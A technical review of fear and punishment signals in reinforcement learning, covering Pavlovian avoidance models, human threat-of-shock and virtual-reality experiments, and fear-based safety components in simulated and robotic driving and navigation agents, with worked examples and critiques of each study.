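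Playing a buzzer many times without a shock normally extinguishes fear of it, but in one experiment dogs kept jumping at the sound even after this was done. This is a problem for Mowrer's claim that fear drives every jump, but less of one for an actor–critic, which stores the preference for jumping separately from the value of the buzzer, so the preference can outlast the fear.

Fear could also push an animal towards withdrawal directly, without first teaching it that withdrawal works. Krypotos and colleagues tested this by showing people two shapes, one of which always came before a shock. They then removed the electrodes and asked participants to make symbolic approach and avoidance responses to the shapes. People were faster to avoid the shape that had signalled shock and to approach the other one than to do the reverse, although their responses had no effect on the shapes and there was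 no longer a shock to prevent.

Such a push can backfire, as the chicks' urge to approach the retreating food did. *Safety out of control* recounts an experiment in which shocks made squirrel monkeys pull at their leashes, and each pull brought the next shock sooner. The monkeys were apparently unable to stop. If fear had acted only as a teaching signal, they should have learned not to pull.

### Two learners in one agent

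Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, built MaxPain, an early engineering version of a separate punishment memory. Q-learning learns what to do by predicting the best case, which does not always produce the safest behaviour. MaxPain therefore runs a second learner in parallel, which learns what not to do by predicting the worst punishment that could follow. The agent scales the two predictions and combines them when it chooses an action.

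The punishment learner is as pessimistic as an agent with w = 0, but its pessimism does not affect the predictions of reward. In the earlier corridor with a harm of 10 at the end, it would predict a punishment of 10 from every position, while the reward learner would still predict the full value of a coin. The scaling then determines which prediction matters more. In a gridworld and a simulation of a car climbing a hill, the punishment learner made early exploration much safer. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) describes a later version that steers a simulated Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot, through mazes. This version sorts the robot's experience into two stores and trains one learner from each.

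### The Pavlovian Avoidance Learning model

Mahajan and colleagues' model, Pavlovian Avoidance Learning (PAL), also has two learners, but its punishment memory rates situations instead of actions. At each step, the fear system extracts the punishment p from the overall reward signal R:

p = −min(R, 0)

A reward of 3 gives p = 0, and a reward of −3 gives p = 3. The system then learns how much punishment to expect from each state s onwards:

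Vₚ(s) ← Vₚ(s) + η (p + γ Vₚ(s′) − Vₚ(s))

The other learner is an ordinary Q-learning system. It learns from the whole signal R, including the punishments.

Every state has one or more built-in withdrawal actions. The agent gives each action a score that depends on the fear weight ω:

score of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω) Q(s, a) + ω Vₚ(s)

score of any other action = (1 − ω) Q(s, a)

Finally, a softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities.

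At the passage, suppose that the trap springs 10 per cent of the time, so that entering is worth 2.6 on average and turning back is worth 0. A harmless trip still costs a scrape of 1 and the trap costs 10, so an agent that has always entered expects a punishment of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. With a softmax temperature of 1, its choices are:

| ω | Score for entering | Score for turning back | Chance of entering |
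|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | 0 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 2.34 | 0.19 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.95 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 1.71 | 19% |

The agent becomes more likely to turn back than to enter once ω passes about 0.58. If it found a bigger reward beyond the passage, Q would rise but Vₚ would stay at 1.9. At ω = 0.9, Q for entering would have to rise from 2.6 to more than 17 before the agent preferred to go in.

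The value of 2.6 already includes the scrapes and the trap, so the fear system counts the same harm a second time. This can protect an agent while its Q-values are still wrong, but once they are right, the added bias can only lower its average return.

#### Letting surprise set the fear weight

Mahajan and colleagues therefore let ω fall as the agent learns. They set it with Pearce–Hall associability, Ω, the running average of the size of prediction errors that served as the learning rate in the hybrid model of fear conditioning:

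Ω ← (1 − cη) Ω + cη |δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

The constant c sets how quickly the average changes, and κ converts the average into a fear weight between 0 and 1. In the main simulation κ was 6.5, η was 0.1 and c was 0.6, so each new error moved the average 6 per cent of the way towards the size of that error.

The rule is simple to compute, but pleasant surprises increase the influence of fear as much as unpleasant ones of the same size. An agent that starts with Ω = 0 and unexpectedly finds a reward of 1 raises its fear weight to 0.39. If it instead steps on a square with a penalty of 0.1, the weight rises only to about 0.04.

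The rule also does not distinguish surprises caused by ignorance from those caused by chance. In the main simulation, 10 per cent of moves went astray however much the agent had learned, and ω settled at 0.42. An agent may therefore stay fearful indefinitely in a random world, even one it understands well.

The equations also imply that fear can fade even when the agent has learned nothing new about the danger. Suppose surprises have raised ω to 0.8 at the passage, and the agent turns back. Turning back produces no punishment and no surprise, so both Vₚ and ω fall at the entrance. With the same settings as above, entering has the higher score again after four retreats. This would help if the trap had been removed, but it would be a serious weakness if the trap were still there and could destroy the agent.

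### Safety against efficiency in simulated mazes

In the main gridworld, the agent received a reward of 1 for crossing from one corner to the opposite one, and some squares on the way carried a penalty of 0.1 each. Mahajan and colleagues trained agents for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured safety by the total pain an agent accumulated while learning, and efficiency by the total number of steps it took.

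With ω fixed at 0.1 or 0.5, agents accumulated less pain than ordinary Q-learners, but the higher weight required more steps, which shows the trade-off between safety and efficiency. At ω = 0.9 the agent did badly on both. Its bias towards withdrawal was so strong that it wandered instead of heading for the goal, and because an episode ended only when it reached the goal, it kept running into painful squares. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one with ω = 0.5 and much more efficient.

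Strong fear can keep an agent from learning about a reward, as an experiment in a T-shaped maze showed. The left arm held a reward of 0.1. The right arm held a reward of 1 behind a painful patch, which carried a penalty of at least 0.5 to cross. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better, and an agent without a fear system chose the two about equally often. As the fixed fear weight rose, agents visited the right arm less, and the value of its reward spread to fewer of the squares leading there. Agents lost little reward by avoiding the right arm in this maze, since the two arms were worth nearly the same. But an agent that rarely crosses the painful patch would be just as slow to discover a reward of 10 behind it.

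Another maze offered three routes with different amounts of pain. Raising ω to 0.7 made the agents safer, but raising it further could increase both pain and the number of steps. With ω = 0.9, an agent spent much of its time on the longest route, which was painless, but random slips sometimes carried it onto painful squares.

A flexible weight also helped in a test Mahajan describes, where the reward moved to a different corner halfway through training. The agent with the flexible weight found the reward efficiently, while an agent with ω fixed at 0.5 stuck more rigidly to what it had learned.

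The comparison somewhat favours the flexible agent, because Mahajan and colleagues searched for good values of c and κ in each maze but tried only three fixed weights in the main gridworld. The best fixed weight differed from maze to maze, so a fairer test would search for the best fixed weight in each maze too. Mahajan and colleagues claim only that some settings of the flexible rule ease the trade-off, and that settings close to the chosen ones also work. A designer who cannot test many settings in advance would have to guess κ.

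The fearful agents also started with knowledge that ordinary Q-learners lacked. To give them built-in withdrawal actions, the researchers first trained a controller in the same maze with only the punishments present. They intended this training to represent what evolution provides, and some animals do have innate escape responses. But it means part of the extra safety came from already knowing which way led out of danger. A robot in an unfamiliar building would have to get that knowledge another way.

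### The jellyfish experiment

Mahajan and colleagues looked for flexible fear in people by having 28 healthy adults complete 240 trials in virtual reality. On each trial, a jellyfish appeared and changed to one of four colours, and the participant had to either touch it or pull their hand back. For two of the colours, the wrong response brought a painful electric shock 80 per cent of the time and the right response brought one 20 per cent of the time. Touching was right for one of these colours and withdrawing was right for the other. The remaining two colours brought a shock half the time whatever the participant did, but in the second half of the experiment they followed the same rule as the first two.

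Participants got about 89 shocks on average. Random responses would have brought about 120, and perfect ones about 66.

The researchers fitted four models. The first only learned from shocks. The second added a general preference for touching or withdrawing, the third also had a fear system with a fixed weight, and the fourth replaced the fixed weight with a flexible one. They then fitted a second set that also predicted reaction times, on the assumption that people decide faster when the scores of the two actions are further apart. Mahajan gives the results on a measure of how well each model predicts data left out of the fit, where lower is better:

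| Model | Choices | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With general preference | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With fixed fear | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| With flexible fear | 7,864 | 12,206 |

The model with a flexible fear system fitted best in both cases. However, the largest improvement in fit came from adding a general preference, which was unrelated to fear and for most people favoured touching. Adding a fixed fear system to that improved the fit very little, so this experiment's evidence for a fear system comes almost entirely from the version whose weight can change.

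Direct tests of the behaviour did not confirm the result. Participants' bias towards withdrawal in the first half just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504), and so did their tendency to withdraw faster than they touched (p = 0.09). Neither bias fell significantly as the outcomes became more controllable (p = 0.76 for choices). Mahajan and colleagues point out that these simple measures cannot distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one. That may explain the null results, but the model comparison still lacks independent support. Skin conductance recordings might have provided it, but participants' movements spoiled them.

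Another weakness of the design is that uncertainty only fell during the session, so a bias that faded for another reason, such as growing used to the shocks, could also favour the flexible model. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would include colours that become less predictable. It should also separate predictability from control. A shock that comes every time, whatever a person does, is completely predictable but uncontrollable. Associability would be low in that case, but an earlier study they cite suggests that people's Pavlovian responses depend on control rather than predictability.

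### Fear bias under threat of shock

The experiment with jellyfish included only healthy people. *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues, 2017) compared 58 healthy people with 43 unmedicated patients who had mood or anxiety disorders. Most of the patients had both generalised anxiety disorder and depression. Participants learned whether to press a button or hold still for each of several cues. For some cues the right response won points, and for others it avoided losing them. In half of the blocks, participants knew that they might get an electric shock at any moment, whatever they did. The researchers gave only four shocks in 480 trials.

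People tend to press when they can win and hold still when they can lose, even when the opposite is correct. This basic bias is well established, and *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* replicated it in 2026. Mkrtchian and colleagues measured its strength by adding a term to the value of pressing:

weight on pressing = Q(press) + b + π V(s)

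Here b is a general tendency to press, and V(s) is the learned value of the cue. When the cue predicts a loss, V(s) is negative, so a larger π makes the person less likely to press. The best-fitting model had separate values of π for wins and losses.

The π for losses was higher in the patients (p = 0.042). The difference was significant under threat of shock (p = 0.006) but not in the safe blocks (p = 0.17). However, threat did not significantly raise π within either group, and π was not reliably related to how anxious people said they were. The model also fitted the data best when Mkrtchian and colleagues treated patients and controls as a single population. They note that this pulls the two groups' estimates together, so a real difference has to be large to show up.

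Binti Affandi, Pike and Robinson (2021), in *Threat of shock promotes passive avoidance, but not active avoidance*, tested 59 healthy people with a similar task in which participants sometimes had to lift a finger off a key instead of pressing it. Under threat, they were right on 49 per cent of trials when they had to press to win, but only 40 per cent when they had to press to avoid a loss. There was no reliable gap without the threat, or for lifting in either condition. So threat seemed to make people hold back from acting, without making them more inclined to pull away. In *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition*, a companion to the 2017 study, people under threat were likewise better at withholding a press and slower to press when they should.

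But in the modelling, the Pavlovian bias did not rise in any condition. Binti Affandi and colleagues had predicted that it would, and they concluded that threat may inhibit action through some other process. This casts doubt on the mechanism but does not contradict the 2017 result, in which threat also did not significantly raise the bias in healthy people. The later model also used one bias parameter for both wins and losses, which makes a change confined to losses harder to detect.

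Both studies used a type of task that measures individuals poorly. Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, cite earlier work in which people's Pavlovian bias scores correlated at only 0.10 when they repeated such a task 6 to 18 months later. Such low reliability could easily hide a link between fear bias and symptoms. Their own version, a game in which players decide which robots need repair, raised the reliability of the model's parameters to between 0.70 and 0.99. The obvious next step would be to repeat the comparison of patients and controls under threat of shock with this improved task, which nobody seems to have done.

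If patients do have a stronger fear bias, it could be too strong all the time or fail to weaken when their surroundings become predictable. Mahajan and colleagues favour the second explanation and extend it to chronic pain, where fear of moving may keep people from learning that they can escape the pain. They predict that helping patients tell what they can control from what they cannot should work better than simply training them to be less fearful. The 2017 model does not test this explanation, because its bias stays constant within each condition.

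### Would greater sensitivity to punishment do the same?

Mahajan and colleagues concede that a single learner which minds punishment more might produce similar behaviour. At the passage the match is exact. Without any harm, entering would be worth 4.5, and the average harm is 1.9, so an agent that multiplies harm by k values entering at 4.5 − 1.9k. The fearful agent in the table prefers to enter under exactly the same conditions as an agent with

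k = 1 / (1 − ω)

A fear weight of 0.5 is thus like counting harm double, and a weight of 0.9 is like counting it ten times. The only difference is that the fearful agent chooses more randomly, because multiplying Q by 1 − ω shrinks the gap between the scores.

The two explanations predict different results when withdrawing is the wrong response. For the jellyfish that people had to touch, touching brings a shock 20 per cent of the time and withdrawing brings one 80 per cent of the time, so with a shock worth −1, touching is better by 0.6. If someone minds shocks twice as much, the gap widens to 1.2 and they should make fewer errors. Someone with ω = 0.5 who has so far responded at random expects a shock half the time, so their score for touching is −0.1 and their score for withdrawing is −0.4 + 0.25 = −0.15. The gap shrinks to 0.05, and this person should make many more errors.

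The 2017 study's model included both sensitivity to punishment and the fear bias, and only the fear bias differed between patients and controls. That difference was weak, so it is at most a hint on this point. Mahajan and colleagues also argue that researchers have identified the brain circuits for Pavlovian fear, including the amygdala, but have found no reliable counterpart for punishment sensitivity. They suggest that the brain may implement punishment sensitivity through the fear system, in which case the two explanations partly describe the same thing.

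If the designer of an artificial agent knows how much harm should count, they can set k directly, which avoids errors like the jellyfish one. A separate fear system is more useful when the agent has to act before its Q-values are reliable and has a withdrawal response that is almost always safe, such as stopping or backing up. It does not guarantee safety, because a large enough reward can still outweigh it, whereas constrained RL puts an explicit limit on harm.

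Mahajan and colleagues also contrast their model with conditional value at risk (CVaR). Under the earlier classification of bad decisions, they regard CVaR as the right solution to the wrong problem and Pavlovian fear as the wrong solution to the right problem. A CVaR agent with α = 0.2 stays out of the passage because of its objective, and would do so even if it had the exact odds. A fearful agent can correctly estimate that entering is worth 2.6 on average and still withdraw. They add that CVaR does not obviously explain why people withdraw faster than they approach.

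The contrast helps find the source of excessive caution, but "the right problem" here means getting the best average return. That fits awkwardly with the original argument for a separate fear system, that later gains cannot make up for some kinds of damage. If a designer accepts that argument, average return is the wrong objective too, and protecting against the worst outcomes may be closer to the right one. In most of the simulations, the penalty for pain was only a fraction of the final reward and pain never permanently stopped the agent, so they did not test the case where a permanent memory of punishment should matter most.

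Mahajan later looked for a way to keep separate values without the errors that a reflex causes. In the resulting theory, an agent learns several values in parallel, such as one for reward and one for threat, and combines them into the best policy for its current priorities. The agent's objective penalizes departures from a default behavior, which can include innate safety habits. The theory is meant to explain some recordings of dopamine activity in animals, but no one has yet run the experiments designed to test its main predictions.

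## Fear signals trained into artificial agents

Some engineers have built a component called "fear" into their agents. Most of these agents represent danger separately from reward, as MaxPain and Pavlovian Avoidance Learning do. The agents differ in what the fear signal predicts, where it enters the agent's learning, and who supplies the knowledge of what is dangerous.

### Agents that forget catastrophes

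A Q-learning agent that stores its values in a table keeps a low value for a state as long as it avoids that state. Tables are impractical for inputs as varied as camera images, so engineers usually estimate values with a neural network. The classic example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns from past experiences drawn from a memory called the replay buffer.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) showed that a DQN can keep repeating its worst mistakes. Once the agent has learned to avoid a catastrophe, it stops collecting examples of it, and newer experiences replace the old ones in the replay buffer. Without those examples, further training can raise the network's value estimates for the dangerous states, and eventually the agent tries them again. A larger penalty does not solve this, because the network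 forgets the penalty too.

Their remedy, which dates from 2016, is a second network with its own memory. The designer decides which events count as catastrophes, and the agent then does three things:

- After a catastrophe, it copies the last k states before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The number k is the *fear radius*.
- After every step, it trains a fear model F on a batch of states, half from each buffer. The model learns to output 1 for danger states and 0 for safe ones, as an estimate of the chance that a catastrophe will follow within k steps.
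- When it updates its values, it subtracts the fear model's output for the next state, multiplied by a penalty λ.

The target for the update becomes

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λ F(s′)

If the next state is a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. The published equation leaves out γ, which is the same as setting it to 1. Catastrophes are rare, so the agent can keep every danger state it has stored.

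Suppose a robot near the top of a staircase values rolling forward at 6. It rolls forward, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a spot where its best action is worth 6. With γ = 0.9 the ordinary target is 6.4, so at a learning rate of 0.2 the value rises to 6.08. If the fear model rates the new spot at 0.3 and λ = 10, the penalty lowers the target by 3 to 3.4, and the value falls to 5.48. The robot becomes less inclined to approach the stairs, although it did not fall this time and may have no falls left in its replay buffer.

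The fear model's output differs from the true probability of catastrophe because half of every training batch consists of danger states. For example, an agent might have stored 100 danger states and 9,900 safe ones. It has passed a certain doorway 1,000 times, and a catastrophe followed ten times, or 1 per cent of the time. The doorway accounts for a tenth of the danger states and a tenth of the safe ones, so a well-trained fear model rates it at 0.5. If the agent then avoids the doorway and stores another 89,100 safe states elsewhere, the doorway's share of the safe states drops to 1 per cent and its rating rises to about 0.91. Fear of an avoided place can therefore grow without any new evidence about it. A designer can correct for this by reweighting the examples to match their true frequencies.

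#### What the experiments found

Lipton and colleagues first tested the method in a toy game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves up or down in small, slightly random steps and earns more reward the higher it is, but dies if it goes over the edge at the top. The best policy is to climb to a certain height and move down whenever it goes above it. An ordinary DQN learned to avoid the edge, but with further training its policy collapsed to always moving up. With a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every fearful agent stopped dying within 14 runs.

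The second test was Cart-Pole, a standard problem in which the agent keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart. With a radius of 5, some fearful agents survived for millions of steps and others failed many times. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model's output rose above zero only in the last five moves before a failure, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling. With a radius of 20, the output rose earlier and more gradually, and the fearful agents far outperformed ordinary ones.

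The researchers also tried three Atari games, treating each lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5. The results varied:

- In Asteroids, the fearful agents scored more and died less.
- In Seaquest, they scored more but died about as often.
- In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the ordinary agent never scored within the time limit, while the fearful one learned quickly.

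The Freeway result probably has little to do with forgetting, because the ordinary agent had not yet learned anything to forget. The fear penalty added feedback in a game that otherwise rewards only a completed crossing.

Lipton and colleagues compared intrinsic fear with ordinary DQNs and with a simpler way to prevent forgetting, which is to replay catastrophes more often. The simpler method did no better than an ordinary DQN. The comparison did not include an agent that optimises the worst outcomes or one that learns under an explicit limit on harm, so the experiments show that intrinsic fear works better than no protection, but not that it works better than these alternatives.

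#### When the radius or the penalty is too large

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the fear penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy in the original task enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, then the fearful agent's average reward per step is at most λε below that policy's. The original best policy is still available to the agent, and the penalty lowers that policy's score by at most λε. The agent picks a policy that scores at least as well after the penalty. Since the penalty only subtracts, the chosen policy's true reward is at least as high as its penalised score.

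With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. With λ = 40 and the same ε, it could be as much as 0.8. If ε exceeds 0.025 at that λ, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the bound is then above 1 and no agent can lose more than 1.

A larger radius expands the danger zone and so increases ε. Suppose a path to a reward of 10 runs four steps from a cliff edge. If the radius is 3, the path lies outside the danger zone and the agent uses it, but a radius of 5 puts the path inside. If the fear model then rates ten steps at 0.4 each and λ = 3, the penalties total 12 and the agent gives up the reward, even if it would never have fallen. If λ = 1, they total 4 and the agent takes the path. The theorem therefore guarantees little when the best route passes close to danger, as it often does in surgery or driving.

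According to a second theorem, the expected loss from errors in the fear model is proportional to λ, grows with the complexity of the network and shrinks with more training examples. But avoidance changes which states the agent visits, so examples collected under an earlier policy may not represent the states it visits later. An appendix adds a term to the bound to account for this.

### Showing an agent what to fear

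Intrinsic fear cannot protect a robot that breaks the first time it falls. People often learn about such dangers from others, as children do when they watch a parent react to a snake. Sanchez, Sahin and Heard tried to give an agent fears in a similar way (*Fear based Intrinsic Reward as a Barrier Function for Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

In one study, researchers used MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds, to train a memory-augmented network, which stores examples and compares new inputs with them. They trained it on views from an empty room, some of which they had labelled as views to avoid. A second network, the agent, then learned to reach a goal in rooms with lava or moving obstacles. It received a penalty that grew as its current view more closely resembled the stored "phobia". The penalty acts as a soft barrier around danger because it lowers the agent's reward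 even without contact.

The barrier did not transfer reliably. In the room with moving obstacles, it worked when the memory network had classified its training examples with 68 to 95 per cent accuracy, but failed at 100 per cent, apparently because the network had memorised details of the empty room. Yet a run with 100 per cent accuracy succeeded in one of the lava rooms. In another lava room, which looked less like the training room, only a run with 72 per cent accuracy produced avoidance. A designer could not have predicted from accuracy alone whether the barrier would transfer. The comparison agent had no safety method and used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm that changes its policy in small steps.

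#### Death without feedback

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, dealt with a harder case, in which death brings no penalty. In the Miniworld Sidewalk environment, an agent that sees only what is in front of it has to reach a goal on a pavement beside a street. Stepping into the street ends the episode but gives an ordinary learner no signal that this was bad. PPO without fear never found the goal.

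The researchers showed the memory network 38 short sequences in which the agent approached the street and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. Each sequence lasted three moves, so the network could learn to recognise approaching the street rather than just the sight of it. While the agent was learning, the network compared its latest moves with these examples and estimated how likely they were to be dangerous. If the estimate passed a threshold, the agent received a penalty. With a low threshold, even a vague resemblance to danger triggered the penalty.

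They ran each version five times for 1,000 episodes, with a maximum of 150 steps per episode:

| Agent | Average steps per episode | Average fear penalty per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 | none |
| Fear of single images | 61 | −29.6 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | −6.2 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | −3.6 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | −9.5 |

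Sanchez and colleagues describe the behaviour at the lowest threshold as extreme risk aversion. In one run, the agent moved to a place where nothing resembled danger. They compare this with theories that people with generalised anxiety disorder attach fear to irrelevant features of a threat. The middle threshold gave the longest episodes, although they had expected the lowest to do so, and the margin was smaller than the variation in the results. The highest threshold let the agent reach the goal more often than the others, but its episodes were shorter than those with no fear.

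All of these agents performed the task poorly. Their average reward for reaching the goal was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for an earlier method that learned from a policy already known to be optimal. Two of the fearful agents survived up to 20 steps longer than the one without fear, which is useful if only survival matters, but their caution did almost nothing to help them reach the goal. Fear was not the main cause of this failure, since PPO without it never reached the goal either.

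The agent that feared single images did worst because it lost about 0.49 per step wherever it was. Death carried no penalty, so a signal meant to prevent death made dying quickly the best way to limit the loss. Intrinsic fear applies the full penalty λ to a catastrophe, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. If λ = 40 and an agent needs three steps to leave a danger zone that the fear model rates at 0.9, it loses 108 by leaving and 40 in an immediate catastrophe. Leaving is then better only if later rewards make up the difference.

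### Fear of imagined accidents

A driving agent can also learn about accidents by imagining them. *Fear-Neuro-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, based on the amygdala, a brain region involved in defensive responses. According to NTU (2024), the Singapore university whose researchers helped develop it, the fear signal combines the car's predictions of bad events with its uncertainty about what will happen.

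*FNI-RL*, the code published by TMIS-Turbo, places this "adversarial imagination" inside a constrained RL agent. Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Brain-SAD* that the system trains two opponents. One tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its accumulated fear below a limit, and the other tries to maximize that fear. The system combines their preferences to choose an action. The second opponent resembles the adversary that Klima and colleagues built into Q-learning, but it tries to raise the predicted danger rather than lower the return. The agent's knowledge of danger comes from the designer's definition of the harms and its own predictions of how they could happen.

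The code trains the car in SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator. Four of its tasks involve turning or crossing at junctions without traffic lights, and the fifth is a longer journey through mixed traffic. He et al. report that the agent outperformed the baseline agents and performed about as well as 30 certified human drivers in a range of safety-critical situations. NTU reports that the agent also had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs, and avoided collisions better than the human drivers when another car suddenly cut in.

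Comparing the agent with people is more informative than comparing it with another program, but this comparison covers only responses to emergencies. Serious accidents are rare in ordinary traffic, so thirty drivers are too few to establish how often people crash there. The result therefore does not show that the agent is as safe as a person over a normal year of driving.

#### Planning for mild fear and braking for strong fear

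Rong and colleagues object that fear in FNI-RL depends on the current state and not on the car's next action. If so, fear lowers the value of every available action by the same amount, so it cannot change which one looks best at that moment. It can only deter the car from getting into high-fear states. This is a rival's description, and TMIS-Turbo's account puts more emphasis on forecasting hazards.

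Brain-SAD calculates fear separately for each possible action. Several learned models of traffic predict the next few steps after the action, and the system combines the average predicted risk of collision with the average uncertainty of the predictions. A policy that seeks reward under a limit on predicted fear stays in control while fear is mild, and a faster emergency policy takes over when fear is strong. This matches the distinction between distant and close threats.

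The emergency policy proposes an action, and the system replaces it with the nearest one that meets certain limits. One limit is the braking that the most threatening nearby car demands:

required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − minimum distance))

A car 25 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres per second must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared to stop 5 metres short of it. From 15 metres away at the same speed, it must brake at 5 metres per second squared. Rong and colleagues call this limit a "dynamic fear boundary", but it follows from the standard physics of stopping in time, so the car does not have to learn it from accidents.

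### Curiosity and calls for help

Some designers have paired fear with curiosity to keep the agent exploring. *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a navigation system for ground vehicles. One part of the system estimates possible hazards and restricts the policy accordingly, while still encouraging the vehicle to explore unknown areas. The other part chooses which past experiences to replay, based on how threatening and unfamiliar they were.

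Weighted replay can make an agent replay rare events much more often. If near-collisions make up 1 per cent of the memory and each has ten times the usual weight, they account for about 9 per cent of what the agent replays. That should slow forgetting, although replaying catastrophes more often did not help in the tests by Lipton and colleagues. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the restriction on the policy. *Including “fear” and “curiosity” in RL applied to robot navigation*, a summary of the work, reports faster learning, higher success rates and greater robustness in simulation and in real-world tests.

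#### A budget for average fear

A system from an overlapping team uses fear to decide when an agent should ask for help. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, published the method, called self-aware guided exploration (SAGE), in August 2026. Its fear signal is

F = β × predicted harm + (1 − β) × model uncertainty

A set of learned models supplies both quantities, and β sets their relative weight. Curiosity is the difference between the state the models predicted and the one that followed. Here, curiosity does not draw the agent towards new things. It makes the agent less tolerant of fear:

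threshold = τₘₐₓ − ρ (τₘₐₓ − τₘᵢₙ)

where ρ runs from 0 to 1 as recent surprise increases. An expert takes over for a short time whenever fear exceeds the threshold. With limits of 0.3 and 0.6, a fear of 0.43 leaves the agent in control when ρ = 0.2, because the threshold is 0.54. When ρ = 0.8, the threshold is 0.36 and the expert takes over. The agent then learns to imitate the expert, most strongly where it estimates that the expert's action was better than its own.

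Fear also affects ordinary learning. The designer sets a limit F₀ on average fear, and the agent maximises its return within that limit. A multiplier λ sets how heavily fear counts against an action. It rises when average fear exceeds F₀, making the agent more cautious, and falls when average fear is below F₀. A limit on the average still allows brief moments of great danger, when the expert should take over.

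The takeovers can also get around information restriction, because the agent sees what lies ahead when an expert drives on. This works only if the expert is willing to enter the situation and can handle it.

The uncertainty term has a weakness like that of the flexible fear weight in Pavlovian Avoidance Learning. Hu and colleagues intend it to measure what the agent does not know, but they calculate it by averaging the models' predicted spreads. If every model predicts that a pedestrian's next position will vary by a metre, the uncertainty is still a metre, even if the agent has nothing left to learn. The difference between the models' predictions would be a better measure of ignorance. With the current measure, some fear may persist in places that are familiar but unpredictable. Brain-SAD averages its predicted spreads in the same way.

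Hu and colleagues also derive a crash penalty meant to make every unsafe course of action score worse than every safe one. The derivation counts fear once per journey, but the learning rule subtracts it at every step, so a crash can still score better than a safe journey. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and a crash happens after five steps. The formula gives a penalty of about 8.6. A journey that earns full rewards and then ends in a crash scores about −1, while a safe journey with no rewards and constant maximum fear scores about −9. This case is extreme, but the same fault led the agent in Sidewalk to die early.

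#### Route changes, traffic and a real robot

In the first experiment, a simulated car trained on one long route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to an unfamiliar one. Fear and takeovers rose immediately, then declined as the agent adapted. Its performance dropped less and recovered faster than the performance of FNI-RL or an ordinary RL agent. However, the expert on the second route was a policy that had already trained there, and the other two agents had no such help, so the experiment cannot show how much of the advantage came from the fear signal.

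The second experiment used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A program also generated harder versions by making dangerous behaviour from the other vehicles, such as sudden cut-ins, more likely. These are the percentages for 100 test scenarios that the agents had not trained on:

| Agent | Ordinary traffic: success | Ordinary traffic: collision | Adversarial traffic: success | Adversarial traffic: collision |
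|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (soft actor–critic) | 71.0 | 21.2 | 46.8 | 43.8 |
| FNI-RL | 83.8 | 12.4 | 63.8 | 29.0 |
| SAGE | 88.4 | 8.8 | 79.6 | 13.2 |

SAGE drove only about 5 per cent slower than the ordinary agent in adversarial traffic, so it did not avoid collisions simply by driving very slowly. Of all these systems, SAGE provides the best evidence of useful caution without much overavoidance, though here too only SAGE could consult an expert during training.

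In a third test, run in the driving simulator CARLA, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck. The ordinary agent kept colliding even after long training, while SAGE gradually learned to respond in time.

Finally, the researchers tested a real wheeled robot in four indoor courses, two of them with a moving obstacle. SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials. HG-DAgger, which learns from human corrections without a fear signal, succeeded in 70. A conventional path planner succeeded in all 40 trials with fixed obstacles but in only 18 of 40 with a moving one. The comparison with HG-DAgger gives a fairer indication of what the fear-based parts add than the comparison with the planner, because SAGE and HG-DAgger both learned from an expert. Even with no failures in 80 trials, SAGE's true failure rate could be as high as about 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

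### What the biology adds

| System | What fear predicts | How it affects learning | Where knowledge of danger comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | Catastrophe within k steps | Penalty in the value update | Catastrophes the agent has suffered |
| Fear barrier and fear conditioning | Resemblance to danger | Penalty added to the reward | Examples from the designer |
| FNI-RL | Bad events and uncertainty | Limit on accumulated fear | Defined harms and imagined accidents |
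| Feariosity | Hazards, alongside novelty | Limits on the policy, weighted replay | Past experience |
| SAGE | Harm and uncertainty | Budget for average fear, imitation | Past experience and an expert |
| Brain-SAD | Collision and uncertainty | Limit on fear, emergency braking | Past experience and a braking formula |

In most of these systems, "fear" could be replaced by "estimated risk" without changing any equations. Subtracting λF(s′) from the learning target has the same effect as subtracting it from the reward, so once the fear model stops changing, an agent with intrinsic fear is an ordinary Q-learner with an extra penalty in its reward function. An agent with a fear budget is a constrained RL agent whose cost is a prediction.

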